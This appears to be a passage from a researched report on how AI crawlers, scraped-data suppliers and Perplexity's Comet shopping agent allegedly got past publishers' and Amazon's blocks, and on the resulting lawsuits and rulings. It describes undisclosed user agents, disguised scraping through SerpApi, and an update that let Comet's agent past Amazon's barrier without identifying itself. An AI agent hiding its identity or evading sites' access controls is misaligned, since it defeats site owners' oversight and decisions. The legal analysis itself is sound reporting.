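Blocking AI companies can also reduce a publisher's readership. PPC Land cites research from Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School, which found that news publishers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks of blocking AI crawlers in robots.txt. The researchers saw the decline in data on people's browsing, so lost bot traffic alone doesn't explain it. A publisher may therefore prefer to admit search crawlers and block agents, which requires being able to tell them apart.

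### How often AI traffic ignores robots.txt

The most widely quoted figures on AI bots and publishers come from TollBit. The website that hosts TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2026) also advertises a "bot & agent paywall" and licensed access to publishers' content. The company gains customers if publishers conclude that robots.txt does not protect them.

TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) found that 13.3% of AI bot visits bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025. In its report for the first half of 2026, about 15% of the AI page fetchers identified on European sites reached addresses that the sites had disallowed, according to PPC Land. ChatGPT-User, ByteDance's Bytespider and a bot called Youbot each fetched disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named them in robots.txt. The 13.3% and 15% figures do not establish a trend, because the first covers AI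 bots in general and the second covers only page fetchers on European sites.

TollBit counts every request for a page that robots.txt disallows as a bypass, even if the developer never said its bot would obey the file. The count is a fair measure of how often bots disregard publishers' rules, but a poorer measure of how often developers break promises. Anthropic promises that all three of its bots will obey robots.txt, while OpenAI and Perplexity make no such promise for pages a user has requested. A low count can also mean that few sites have rules against a bot. Only 9% of European sites disallow Anthropic's Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America.

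TollBit's comparison of Europe with North America has drawn more doubt. It found that AI bots ignored the median European site's instructions nearly three times as often as those of North American sites, and that the median number of AI scrapes was four times as high in Europe. Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds* (2026) reports that only 456 of the 3,906 publishers in the sample were European. Data from Cloudflare and DataDome, which also sells bot protection, did not show the same gap in scraping.

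TollBit's figures are almost no use for measuring AI browsers, because TollBit can count only the bots it identifies. Atlas's visit to MIT Technology Review would most likely have been counted as human. TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* gives TollBit's estimate for the end of 2025 as one AI visit for every 31 human visits, up from one in 200 at the start of that year. If agents in ordinary-looking browsers are counted as human, the true share of AI traffic is higher.

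### The publishers' suits against Perplexity

Several publishers have gone to court over AI companies' alleged evasion of their blocks. The New York Times sued Perplexity on 5 December 2025, alleging conduct much like what Cloudflare had described that August. According to The Decoder's *NYT sues AI search engine Perplexity for alleged content misuse*, the newspaper disallowed Perplexity's crawlers in robots.txt in early 2024 and, when that failed, put a "hard block" on them. It claims that Perplexity then kept reading the site through undisclosed user agents. The complaint alleges more than 175,000 attempts to access the site in August 2025 alone, according to IPWatchdog's *New York Times Sues Perplexity AI in Latest IP Case* (2025). The block may have stopped some of these attempts before any article was copied.

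The New York Times's complaint lists the Comet browser among the products that use the newspaper's content, but the evasion it alleges is by Perplexity's crawlers. The case therefore does not centre on the Tow Center's finding about overlays.

The Chicago Tribune sued Perplexity the same day. According to Press Gazette, Perplexity's lawyers had written in an earlier exchange of letters that, to the company's knowledge, it had not accessed content from the Tribune's publishing group where robots.txt was in place. The Tribune says this was wrong and that Perplexity's answers contained verbatim and near-verbatim copies of its articles.

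In April 2026 Perplexity asked the court to dismiss much of both cases. Perplexity's *Consolidated Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motions to Dismiss* (2026) argues that when a user asks for a detailed summary of a particular article, the user makes any resulting copy. It relies on a 2008 appeal ruling about a cable company's remote video recorder, which held that the customer who chose a programme did the copying, not the company that ran the machine. Perplexity made a similar argument when it defended its fetcher in reply to Cloudflare.

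But the motion concerns only the answers Perplexity gives. Even if Perplexity wins, the claim that it copied the publishers' pages by crawling and scraping their websites will go forward, and that claim is the one closest to the alleged evasion. Perplexity has not conceded it, and expects to argue later that its use of the material was fair. In response to the motion, the publishers said in May that Perplexity could not blame users for the output of a system it had built from copied news, Law360 reported. The court appears not to have ruled on the motion by early December 2026.

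The oldest of the publishers' suits is further along. Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, and the New York Post sued Perplexity in October 2024, accusing it of copying "massive amounts" of their articles. Their case does not seem to focus on evasion of blocks. In August 2025 a judge refused to dismiss the case or move it to California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Can't Escape Dow Jones Training Copyright Suit* (2025). In April 2026 the court ordered Perplexity to hand over seven more months of logs of its users' activity, according to Law360's *Dow Jones & Company, Inc. et al v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. The logs could be evidence of how often people use Perplexity in place of the newspapers. The judge also extended the deadline for exchanging evidence to 19 October, according to *Dow Jones v. Perplexity* on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright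 cases.

CNN also sued Perplexity on 29 May 2026, after licensing talks between them failed. CNN argues that the talks prove Perplexity knew it lacked permission, and it said of paying for journalism, "There is no free option." Perplexity replied, "You can't copyright facts." Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit* reports that Perplexity has since asked the court to narrow this case too. The Japanese newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun and the reference publisher Encyclopedia Britannica had already sued in 2025. Yomiuri alleged that Perplexity acquired 119,467 of its articles in about five months, and asked for ¥16,500 for each.

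Other AI companies besides Perplexity have been sued over claims that they got around blocks. Press Gazette lists a suit by American and Canadian publishers who say the AI company Cohere copied articles from behind paywalls and from sites that had blocked its bot. It also lists a suit in Brazil, where the newspaper Folha says OpenAI bypassed its defences daily.

The kind of block matters in these cases. In December 2025 a New York judge ruled in the litigation against OpenAI that crawling a site in breach of robots.txt does not violate the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's ban on circumventing technical locks on copyrighted works. Sookman, in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*, calls it the first such ruling in an AI copyright case. Lawyers interviewed for Bloomberg Law's *News Outlets' Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat* (2026) likewise compared robots.txt to a "keep off grass" sign. One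 of them, Avery Williams, thought that getting around a hard block could support a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against unauthorised access to computers. As of February 2026, neither the Times nor Dow Jones had made a CFAA claim.

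## Reddit and Google against the companies that sell scraped pages

An AI developer can get text from a site that blocks it by buying the text from a supplier that gets past the block. The supplier then handles any disguise. Reddit, the discussion site, sued Perplexity and three such suppliers in October 2025. Two months later, Google sued one of the suppliers, SerpApi. Both suits rely on a US copyright law against breaking digital locks. By late 2026, Reddit's case was going ahead, but a judge had dismissed Google's twice.

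### How the purchase works

SerpApi is a Texas company with about 42 staff. It runs customers' searches on Google and returns the results in a form that software can easily use. The results include snippets, which are short extracts from the linked pages, so a customer can get text from Reddit without contacting Reddit. The customer's name doesn't appear in Google's logs, which record a search by what looks like a person, or in Reddit's, which record only Google's earlier visit to index the page.

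SerpApi has been open about disguising its scraping. According to Reddit's *Complaint* (2025), the company told customers on its website that they "don't need to care" about CAPTCHAs or being blocked by Google. Its founder, Julien Khaleghy, described "fake browsers using a multitude of IP addresses" that Google takes for normal users.

Customers pay for scraped results partly because Google won't sell them the same thing. Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) reports that Google's search API is limited to 10,000 queries a day, takes no new customers and will close on 1 January 2027. Google offers results from the full web only to selected partners. SerpApi charges about $9 to $25 per 1,000 searches, compared with $5 for Google's API.

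Reddit also sells its content, but only under licence. Google reportedly pays about $60 million a year for it. Perplexity advertised in September 2024 that it had answered 250 million questions in a month. Running one SerpApi search for each question would cost roughly $27 million to $75 million a year at those prices, though a customer of that size would probably get a discount. That is similar to Google's reported fee for Reddit alone, but it would buy extracts from every site that appears in Google's results.

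### What Reddit alleges

Since about June 2024, Reddit's robots.txt has disallowed all crawlers. Simon Willison (2024), a software developer and blogger, noted that Google was then the only search engine that still worked on Reddit, and suspected that Google's licence was the reason. Reddit also uses CAPTCHAs and limits how many pages one IP address can request.

Reddit filed its complaint in federal court in Manhattan on 22 October 2025. It accuses SerpApi, the Lithuanian company Oxylabs and AWMProxy of taking Reddit's content from Google's results because they could not get it from Reddit itself. According to Reddit, AWMProxy is a former Russian botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Reddit compares the three to robbers who can't get into a bank vault and so break into the armoured truck. Reddit also accuses Perplexity of being a willing customer of at least one of the three.

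Reddit subpoenaed Google for data on the scale of the scraping. According to Google's figures, SerpApi automatically opened about 1.84 billion search results pages containing Reddit content between 1 and 13 July 2025, Oxylabs opened 781 million and AWMProxy opened 482 million. The total of 3.1 billion is slightly more than the "almost three billion" in the complaint's opening pages. These counts show how large the trade is but not how much of it served Perplexity, because they include searches for all the suppliers' customers, and SerpApi's website also listed KPMG, Morgan Stanley and the United Nations. They also include any search that happened to return a Reddit page, such as one for "classic movies".

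In May 2024 Reddit sent Perplexity a letter telling it to stop using Reddit's content commercially without a licence, however it obtained that content. Perplexity replied that it did not train models on Reddit and would respect Reddit's robots.txt. Perplexity's citations of Reddit then rose forty-fold, according to the complaint, which cites an outside analyst's blog post. The analyst had guessed that the two companies must have signed a deal.

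Perplexity could keep its promise about robots.txt and still buy Reddit's text elsewhere, since the file covers only visits to Reddit's own site. So it matters that Reddit had already objected, in its letter, to Perplexity getting the content by other means.

### The test post

Reddit tested how Perplexity was getting its content by publishing a post that only Google's search engine could crawl and that appeared nowhere else on the internet. Within hours, Perplexity's answers included the post's content. Reddit concluded that Perplexity or one of the suppliers must have taken it from Google's results.

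The reasoning is the same as in Cloudflare's test of Perplexity with unlisted domains. If Reddit set up the post as it describes, the test is good evidence that the text came through Google, but weaker evidence about who fetched it. Perplexity might have used a supplier that Reddit did not sue, or searched Google with its own software. Reddit alleges that Perplexity "or its agents" worked with "one or more" of the three, which allows for this doubt. The best evidence that SerpApi in particular was involved is that its website named Perplexity as a customer.

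### The law against breaking digital locks

Both suits use section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress wrote with pirated DVDs and software in mind. Separate parts of the section forbid circumventing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, selling tools for doing so, and selling tools that defeat measures against copying rather than access.

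The DMCA is useful to Reddit and Google because neither owns most of the material at stake. Reddit's users keep the copyright in their posts, and Google's results consist largely of other people's pages. The copyright owner would have to bring an ordinary infringement suit, whereas the DMCA lets "any person injured" by circumvention sue. It also allows damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. SerpApi has calculated that the minimum, applied to Google's count of SerpApi's searches, would come to $7.06 trillion.

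The law protects only real barriers, and robots.txt is not one under the Ziff Davis ruling that Sookman reported. Reddit and Google therefore rely on SearchGuard, an anti-bot system that Google introduced in January 2025. It gives visitors CAPTCHAs and small tests that their browsers must run, and withholds results from those that fail. According to RightsTech's *The API Hole*, Google complained that automated searches used its processing power and brought in no advertising revenue. SerpApi has used this commercial motive to argue that SearchGuard was never meant to protect copyright.

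### The ruling in Reddit's case

Perplexity mainly argued that it had only been a customer. In January 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026) reported that the company argued the DMCA makes no one liable for "merely buying scraped data", and that a long "daisy chain" of steps separated it from any wrongdoing. Reddit amended its complaint in February, and both Perplexity and SerpApi asked the court to dismiss the new version. SerpApi (2026) accused Reddit of trying to profit from what millions of people had posted publicly and in good faith.

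On 31 July 2026 Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of the case proceed. The defendants had argued that SearchGuard can't control access to pages that anyone can read in a browser. The judge disagreed, comparing SearchGuard to a facial-recognition lock that opens a front door for residents but not for other visitors. He also found it plausible that some snippets are creative enough for copyright, since many run to several sentences. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) gives the fullest summary of the ruling.

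Reddit also had to show that SearchGuard operated with the copyright owners' authority. The judge looked at the agreement in which users grant rights to Reddit and at Reddit's agreement with Google. He held that owners need only authorise protective measures in general and don't have to approve a particular system. Otherwise companies would have to rewrite their licences whenever they changed their security.

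The ruling's treatment of Perplexity is the most important part for AI developers. According to Reddit, Perplexity set the terms of the searches and "conduct[ed] the actual queries itself". The judge therefore treated SerpApi as the maker of a circumvention tool and Perplexity as its user, which made the chain of steps much shorter than Perplexity had claimed. RightsTech's *Reddit keeps its strange DMCA fight over Google search results alive* (2026) reports that he also allowed a conspiracy claim against the two to proceed, on the basis that SerpApi supplied the product and Perplexity paid for it. A developer that bought a finished collection of pages without choosing the searches might still have the defence that Perplexity tried to use.

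The judge did, however, dismiss Reddit's claim under the third part of the law, because SearchGuard controls who sees a page, not what they do with it afterwards. He also dismissed its claims of unfair competition and unjust enrichment, which he considered copyright claims under other names. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so no court has yet found that Perplexity used SerpApi to get the test post or anything else from Reddit.

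The case was still active in November, when Perplexity gave up trying to hire a law firm that had once represented Reddit, according to Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit*.

### Google's suit against SerpApi

Google sued SerpApi on 19 December 2025 in federal court in California, alleging that the company sends it hundreds of millions of fake searches a day. Google did not sue any of SerpApi's customers.

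SerpApi argued that imitating a person's browser does not break an access control. Its lawyers wrote that Google alleged no "impairment, deactivation, or removal" of any access system, according to MediaPost's *Data Scraper Urges Judge To Throw Out Google Lawsuit*. They also cited an appeals ruling about printer cartridges, in which the court reasoned that a lock on a house's back door does not control access if the front door has no lock. In SerpApi's argument, PPC Land explains, the front door is the original website, where anyone can read the page without encountering SearchGuard. The analogy fits most sites in Google's results but fits Reddit poorly, because Reddit has its own defenses against automated visitors.

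On 20 July 2026 Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Google's suit. Her dismissal is final for the part about results that contain no copyrighted material, because the DMCA does not protect technical barriers around links and facts. Search Engine World's *In a Win for SEO's and Webmasters, Googles' SERPAPI "Scraping" Lawsuit Tossed* notes that she let Google try again over copyrighted items that it displays under licence, such as some images in the information boxes beside its results. Google would have to show that the owners had authorised the use of SearchGuard to protect them.

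Google filed a new complaint on 10 August that relied on its Reddit licence, two unnamed content partners and its own privacy policy. On 9 November the judge found all four insufficient and called the claims about one of the partners "bare and conclusory". Schwartz (2026), in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*, reported that Google had until 30 November to amend again and would otherwise lose the case permanently. No news outlet appears to have reported by early December whether Google met the deadline.

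SerpApi (2026) overstated the July ruling by describing it as a rejection of Google's attempt to control "access to public pages". Schwartz points out that the judge has not ruled SerpApi's scraping lawful, and Novaknown lists several points she decided in Google's favour, including that false browser identities, changing IP addresses and automated CAPTCHA-solving can count as circumvention. So judges in both cases have accepted that posing as a person can amount to circumventing a technical barrier. Google lost because it did not show that its barrier protected copyrighted works on their owners' behalf.

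Neither ruling binds the other court, and the two are hardest to reconcile on the Reddit licence. Engelmayer distinguished his decision from the first Google ruling because Google had said only that it held licences, while Reddit described what its licence required. Google then described the same licence in its second complaint. According to PPC Land, Google quoted Reddit's statement that it had "always authorized its partners" to protect the content, and alleged that Reddit had specifically asked for technical measures against scrapers. The California judge still did not think this showed authority from the people who own the posts.

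### Ordinary purchase or hidden visitor

There is a good case that Perplexity was simply buying search results. Businesses have long paid for them to see how their websites rank, and most of SerpApi's named customers don't run answer engines. SerpApi disguises its searches because Google blocks automated ones, and it would do so whether or not Perplexity was a customer. SerpApi also named Perplexity on its website, which would be odd if the aim was secrecy. Reddit's complaint cites a headline in The Information, a technology news site, that lists ChatGPT among SerpApi's users. OpenAI already had a licence from Reddit, so avoiding Reddit's fee can't be the only reason to buy from SerpApi.

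The plaintiffs' own businesses also support this reading. Google built its search engine by copying other people's sites, and Michael Tsai's *Google Sues SerpApi* (2025) quotes SerpApi calling Google "the largest scraper in the world". Reddit charges AI companies for posts that its users wrote for free. Masnick (2026), in *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, sees both suits as attempts to charge for access to the open web. Google also has a reason to limit who can buy its results, since some buyers compete with it.

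But fees aren't Reddit's only reason to control who copies its posts. When someone deletes a post about their health or an addiction, Reddit can require its licensees to respect the deletion. It can't require this of a company that bought a copy elsewhere. Engelmayer gave weight to this harm when he decided that Reddit could sue.

Reddit had blocked Perplexity's crawlers and told it in writing not to use the content by any route. If the allegations are true, Perplexity then got around that refusal, whatever its intent, by buying the content from SerpApi, which advertised its ability to get past blocks. Perplexity could not plausibly have thought that Google was knowingly allowing these searches. No public evidence shows that Perplexity chose SerpApi to stay out of anyone's logs, and price and convenience would explain the choice just as well. Perplexity had a similar arrangement with Browserbase,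 whose rented browsers it blamed for the traffic that Cloudflare reported.

A developer that buys scraped pages from a supplier is also harder to trace than one that sends a declared fetcher, because the fetcher's name appears in the site's log. Reddit needed Google's records and a planted post to build its case, and even then it could not say for certain which supplier had provided the text.

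## Amazon's lawsuit over Perplexity's shopping agent

Purchased text is of little use to a shopping agent, which has to log in to the customer's account and place an order. Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, has a built-in agent that can do this on Amazon. Amazon sued Perplexity over the agent in November 2025 and won an injunction in March 2026, but a federal appeals court overturned the injunction in August. The court held that Perplexity had probably not broken the main US computer-crime law, because the customer is the one who accesses Amazon when Comet's agent shops there. It did not decide whether the agent must identify itself.

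### Amazon's warnings and the block of August 2025

Amazon began warning Perplexity in November 2024, before Comet's release, that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use its store. Perplexity then released Comet with an optional agent that the courts call the Assistant. Comet looked like Chrome to Amazon's servers, whether the customer or the Assistant was clicking.

Much of the account of what happened next comes from Amazon's complaint, as described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon says it told Perplexity that all AI agents must "act transparently" in its store, and that Perplexity executive Dmitry Shevelenko replied that Comet was not "agentic". Amazon calls that reply false, citing Perplexity's own marketing.

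On 19 August 2025 Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet's agent out of customers' private accounts. Amazon alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that let the agent back in. In September Amazon raised the matter twice with Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, and it later sent a letter demanding that Perplexity stop. Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity's AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026). Amazon sued on 4 November. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025), Amazon accused Perplexity of committing computer fraud by failing to disclose when Comet is shopping for a real person.

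If Amazon is right about the update, Comet's agent was undeclared before 19 August and disguised from 20 August. The timing suggests that Perplexity was responding to the block but doesn't prove it, since browser makers release updates often. Perplexity's internal records should show why it made the change. Neither court based its ruling on this point.

The agent's failure to identify itself is better established. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, Wu's commentary for a Harvard law journal, quotes the appeals court's opinion as placing Perplexity's decision not to use a "user-agent string" at "the core of the dispute". The court's wording is loose, because every browser sends a user-agent string. The court meant one that would show Amazon when the customer had switched the agent on.

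### Advertising and rival shopping agents

Many sellers pay Amazon to place their products near the top of its search results, and advertising brings the company tens of billions of dollars a year. A customer looking for a phone charger may click on a sponsored listing before reaching a cheaper one. An agent told to find the cheapest charger with good reviews has less reason to stop at the sponsored listing, and the customer may never see the advertisement.

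Perplexity has made this its main explanation of the lawsuit. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over 'Agentic' Shopping Tool* (2025) quotes a company statement that "Easier shopping means more transactions and happier customers," to which Perplexity added that Amazon didn't care. In June 2026 Perplexity still complained about the "pervasive advertising Amazon bombards its users with", according to a news report carried by Stockopedia.

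Perplexity has an interest in describing Amazon this way, but Amazon's own objections partly support the description. Amazon complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages and show people products without regard to their shopping history. Customers may find Amazon's personalised recommendations useful, but the recommendations are also one of the ways Amazon persuades people to buy more.

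Amazon also sells through its own agents. Its assistant Rufus recommends products and manages shopping baskets, and "Buy for Me" lets people order from other brands' websites inside the Amazon app. If customers start shopping in Perplexity's Comet instead, Perplexity can influence which shop they try first. Amazon would still get some of the orders, but it would have less control over what customers see before they choose.

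Perplexity has as much at stake, because a shopping agent that cannot open the largest online shop is hard to sell. Amazon had already refused permission, so Perplexity could expect Amazon to block an agent that identified itself. *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), a guide to the ruling by the law firm Ropes & Gray, says the missing user-agent string would have let Amazon "identify and block the Assistant". Perplexity therefore had a clear commercial reason to leave the string out, whatever it believed about its users' rights.

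### Amazon's rules for agents, and its own agent

Amazon wants outside shopping agents to be open about what they are and to stay away from shops that don't want them. Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson said in September 2026 that such services should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate" (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). She compared them to food delivery apps, which take orders for restaurants.

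The delivery app comparison fits Buy for Me better than it fits Comet. A delivery app shows restaurants' dishes and takes orders on its own pages, much as Buy for Me shows other brands' products inside Amazon's app. Comet opens Amazon's own website in the customer's browser, and Amazon takes the order.

Amazon has also had trouble meeting its second demand. Wu cites a January 2026 report in the trade publication Modern Retail that brands were upset to find Buy for Me featuring their products without permission. Their complaint makes it harder for Amazon to argue that a purchasing agent needs the shop's agreement first, though it doesn't show that Amazon hides its agent from other shops.

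Other companies have tried to settle these terms by agreement. Wu points to Shopify, which lets agents find products and check out through its own systems, and to a standard from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe that lets shops sell inside ChatGPT. An agent has little reason to hide from a shop that has agreed to serve it, but Perplexity had no such agreement with Amazon.

### The injunction of March 2026

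Amazon sued under the CFAA and a similar California law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA). The CFAA provision Amazon relied on forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or beyond what is authorised, and obtaining information from it. The CFAA is a criminal law, but a company that has lost at least $5,000 within a year can also sue under it.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's agent out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. At this stage a judge considers only who is likely to win and what harm each side would suffer in the meantime. Chesney found "strong evidence" for Amazon, though Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that she thought the question was close.

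Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Power ran a rival social network, and Facebook users had given it their passwords so it could work inside their accounts. Facebook told Power to stop, but Power carried on. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the court held the users' consent was no longer enough once Facebook had withdrawn its own. No court had applied this rule to AI agents before.

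Comet is a close parallel. Amazon's customers had given the Assistant permission to enter their accounts, but Amazon had not, so on Chesney's reading Perplexity's access was unauthorised.

The order never took effect because two Ninth Circuit judges suspended it on 17 March, the day it was due to start, until the court could hear Perplexity's appeal (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

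### Why the appeals court held that the customer accesses Amazon

At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung said, "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy." He suggested that the customer might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. Perplexity instead compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card number at checkout without anyone considering Apple a visitor to the store.

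The three judges ruled for Perplexity on 4 August 2026 in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith, in appeal No. 26-1444. They began with the route that information takes. When a customer asks the Assistant for a phone charger:

1. The customer's browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back an instruction, such as which button to press.
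4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which sends any new request to Amazon.

Perplexity's and Amazon's computers never communicate directly. The judges started from this fact and asked whether Perplexity was nevertheless using the Assistant as a tool to get into Amazon. Amazon argued that it was, because Perplexity's servers choose what the Assistant does next, which is much more than filling in an address.

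The judges rejected this. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person". The customer is the one using it. Perplexity receives screenshots and sends instructions, but in the judges' view those acts "by themselves" do not amount to entering Amazon's servers.

They took the idea of entry from *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court case about a police sergeant who looked up a licence plate for money. The sergeant was entitled to use the database, though not for that purpose, and the Court held that he had not violated the CFAA. The Court described access as entering a computer system or a part of one.

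*Power Ventures* was the harder precedent, because the Ninth Circuit has to follow its own earlier rulings. The judges left it in place but pointed out that the 2016 court had "assumed without discussion" that Power accessed Facebook and had spent most of its analysis on whether Power was authorised. That left them free to decide what access means. In their reading, a developer's need for the site's permission becomes an issue only after a plaintiff has shown that the developer itself accessed the site.

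They also compared the Assistant with a browser extension in *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 lower-court case. BrandTotal's extension collected data that Meta had already sent to users' browsers, and the court held that this passive collection did not access Meta's servers. In the opinion, Smith acknowledges that the Assistant does more than this. But in both cases the developer's own servers had no direct contact with the website, which Ropes & Gray consider the decisive fact.

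Perplexity also benefited from the rule that courts read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour. The judges worried that Amazon's reading of the CFAA could expose ordinary customers to prosecution for using the Assistant. They also thought that Congress had written the law against hacking, and that this dispute was far from hacking.

### Weak points in the reasoning

The judges accurately describe who contacts whom, but they give little weight to who decides what the Assistant does. When a customer asks for a charger, Perplexity's servers, not the customer, determine which pages the Assistant opens and which buttons it presses. The opinion itself says the Assistant cannot "operate wholly independently" of the user's direction and the servers' instructions, in a passage quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th circuit reverses injunction* (2026).

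This reasoning fits the California law less well, because that law also covers "causing" a computer to be accessed, and its definition of access includes causing input to a computer. Sending an instruction that makes a browser press "Buy" looks much like causing input. The judges accepted that the California definition may be broader, but held that the question is still which person accesses the computer or causes the access, and they reached the same conclusion as before. Their reasons for setting aside the possibility that Perplexity causes the access are thin.

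By contrast, Ticketmaster won a 2007 suit against RMG on several legal theories. The law professor Eric Goldman discusses that case in his comments in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), published on his blog. As Goldman understands the facts, RMG supplied software that ticket brokers used to buy up scarce tickets, and relayed their requests through many IP addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. Goldman asks whether the Ninth Circuit's reasoning would have left Ticketmaster with claims only against the brokers, or whether Amazon should win against Perplexity on other grounds.

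McCarthy, who had called the district court's decision "shockingly poor", thinks the appeals court replaced a bad precedent with a better one. McCarthy also warns that Perplexity "might not be out of the woods just yet".

### What the court left open

The opinion covers only two computer-crime laws and one agent design. The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they left other claims, such as torts, for other cases. According to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), they did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation or whether Amazon had lost the required $5,000. HaystackID reports that they also did not consider the CFAA's separate fraud provision, because Amazon had not pressed it on appeal. An allegation that Perplexity concealed its agent might have mattered more under that provision than under a law about entry.

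| Question | District court, March 2026 | Appeals court, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who accesses Amazon's computers? | Probably Perplexity | Probably the customer alone |
| Did Perplexity need Amazon's permission? | Probably yes | Not decided |
| Did Perplexity update Comet to get past the block? | Not a basis for the ruling | Not a basis for the ruling |
| Would Amazon suffer lasting harm without an injunction? | Probably yes | Amazon's evidence was weak |
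| Must an agent identify itself? | Not a basis for the ruling | Not decided |

The ruling does not directly affect the copyright law against breaking digital locks, which Reddit is using against Perplexity in New York, and a retailer needs no statute to put up a technical block. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, therefore goes too far in concluding that retailers and publishers now face agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar".

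Contract law remains the most obvious route for Amazon. A footnote in the opinion states that Amazon can still "regulate access to Amazon.com via private terms of service for its users". Ropes & Gray point to the dispute between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2022 that hiQ had probably not violated the CFAA by copying public LinkedIn profiles, but LinkedIn then won on its user agreement, which hiQ had breached by scraping and using fake profiles. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

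But hiQ had broken an agreement of its own, while Amazon's terms are with its customers. Amazon could close the account of anyone who sends an agent to its store, but Wu finds nothing in the court record to suggest that it has done so over the Assistant. Amazon has an obvious reason to hesitate, since these customers are trying to buy something. To hold Perplexity itself liable, Amazon may need a related claim such as tortious interference, which means wrongfully disrupting someone else's contract. Wilson Sonsini mentions it among the theories the court did not consider.

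The court also did not decide how it would rule on a different design. A cloud agent such as ChatGPT Agent runs its browser on the developer's machines, so those machines contact the shop directly. Under the August ruling, the developer of such an agent is more exposed to a CFAA claim than Perplexity was. Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their agents visit.

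Running the agent on the customer's own computer lowers a developer's legal risk under this ruling and also makes an undeclared agent harder to detect. Perplexity may have chosen this design for other reasons, such as keeping passwords on customers' own machines, but other developers now have a legal reason to copy it.

### Whether an agent inherits its user's rights

Perplexity argues more broadly that an agent may go wherever its user may go. Wu develops this argument most fully, proposing that courts presume an agent carrying out its user's task has the user's authorisation, whether it runs on a laptop or in a data centre.

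The proposal rests on the law of agency, which governs what one person may do on another's behalf. An account holder can normally send someone else to act for them, within the limits of the task. Software can't hold authority, so the developer inherits the customer's permission and is the party that can exceed it. A customer who asks Comet to buy a charger authorises whatever is needed to buy it. If Perplexity used the same session to collect Amazon's prices for its own product, it would exceed that permission, and Amazon could sue it for unauthorised access.

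Wu finds support in an earlier Ninth Circuit case about Rimini Street, a company that used automated tools to download Oracle's support files for Oracle's own customers. Oracle's terms forbade automated downloading, but the court held that using a forbidden method to take files the customers were entitled to did not violate California's computer-crime law.

Wu applies the same reasoning to the August 2025 update. Amazon's barrier rejected the software that a logged-in customer was using, but it didn't cancel the customer's password. Wu regards this as a term of service "dressed in code". On this view, getting past the barrier so that the customer could finish shopping did not turn permitted access into trespass. The Supreme Court has not settled whether only technical limits on access count, or also limits in contracts and policies, a question it expressly left open in *Van Buren*.

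This is a good argument against treating Comet's users or developer as hackers. It is much weaker as a defence of concealment, because an agent could have all its user's rights and still identify itself as an agent. Wu's test also depends on knowing what the customer asked for, which Amazon cannot see. Wu answers that Amazon can examine the requests that reach its servers and get the rest through a lawsuit, but suing is a slow and expensive way to check a purchase.

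### The arguments over identification

Amazon's best argument for requiring agents to identify themselves is security. Its accounts hold saved cards, addresses and years of orders, and it has to decide within moments whether a purchase is genuine. If it knows an agent is placing an expensive order, it can ask the customer to confirm it. If a faulty update made an agent order the wrong size of shoe for thousands of people, identification would let Amazon trace the returns to one developer.

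When Amazon asked for a rehearing in August, it warned of "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents" entering secure systems and argued that website owners are best placed to guard against them (MLex, 2026). It called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The News/Media Alliance (2026), a trade group for news organisations, filed a brief supporting the injunction.

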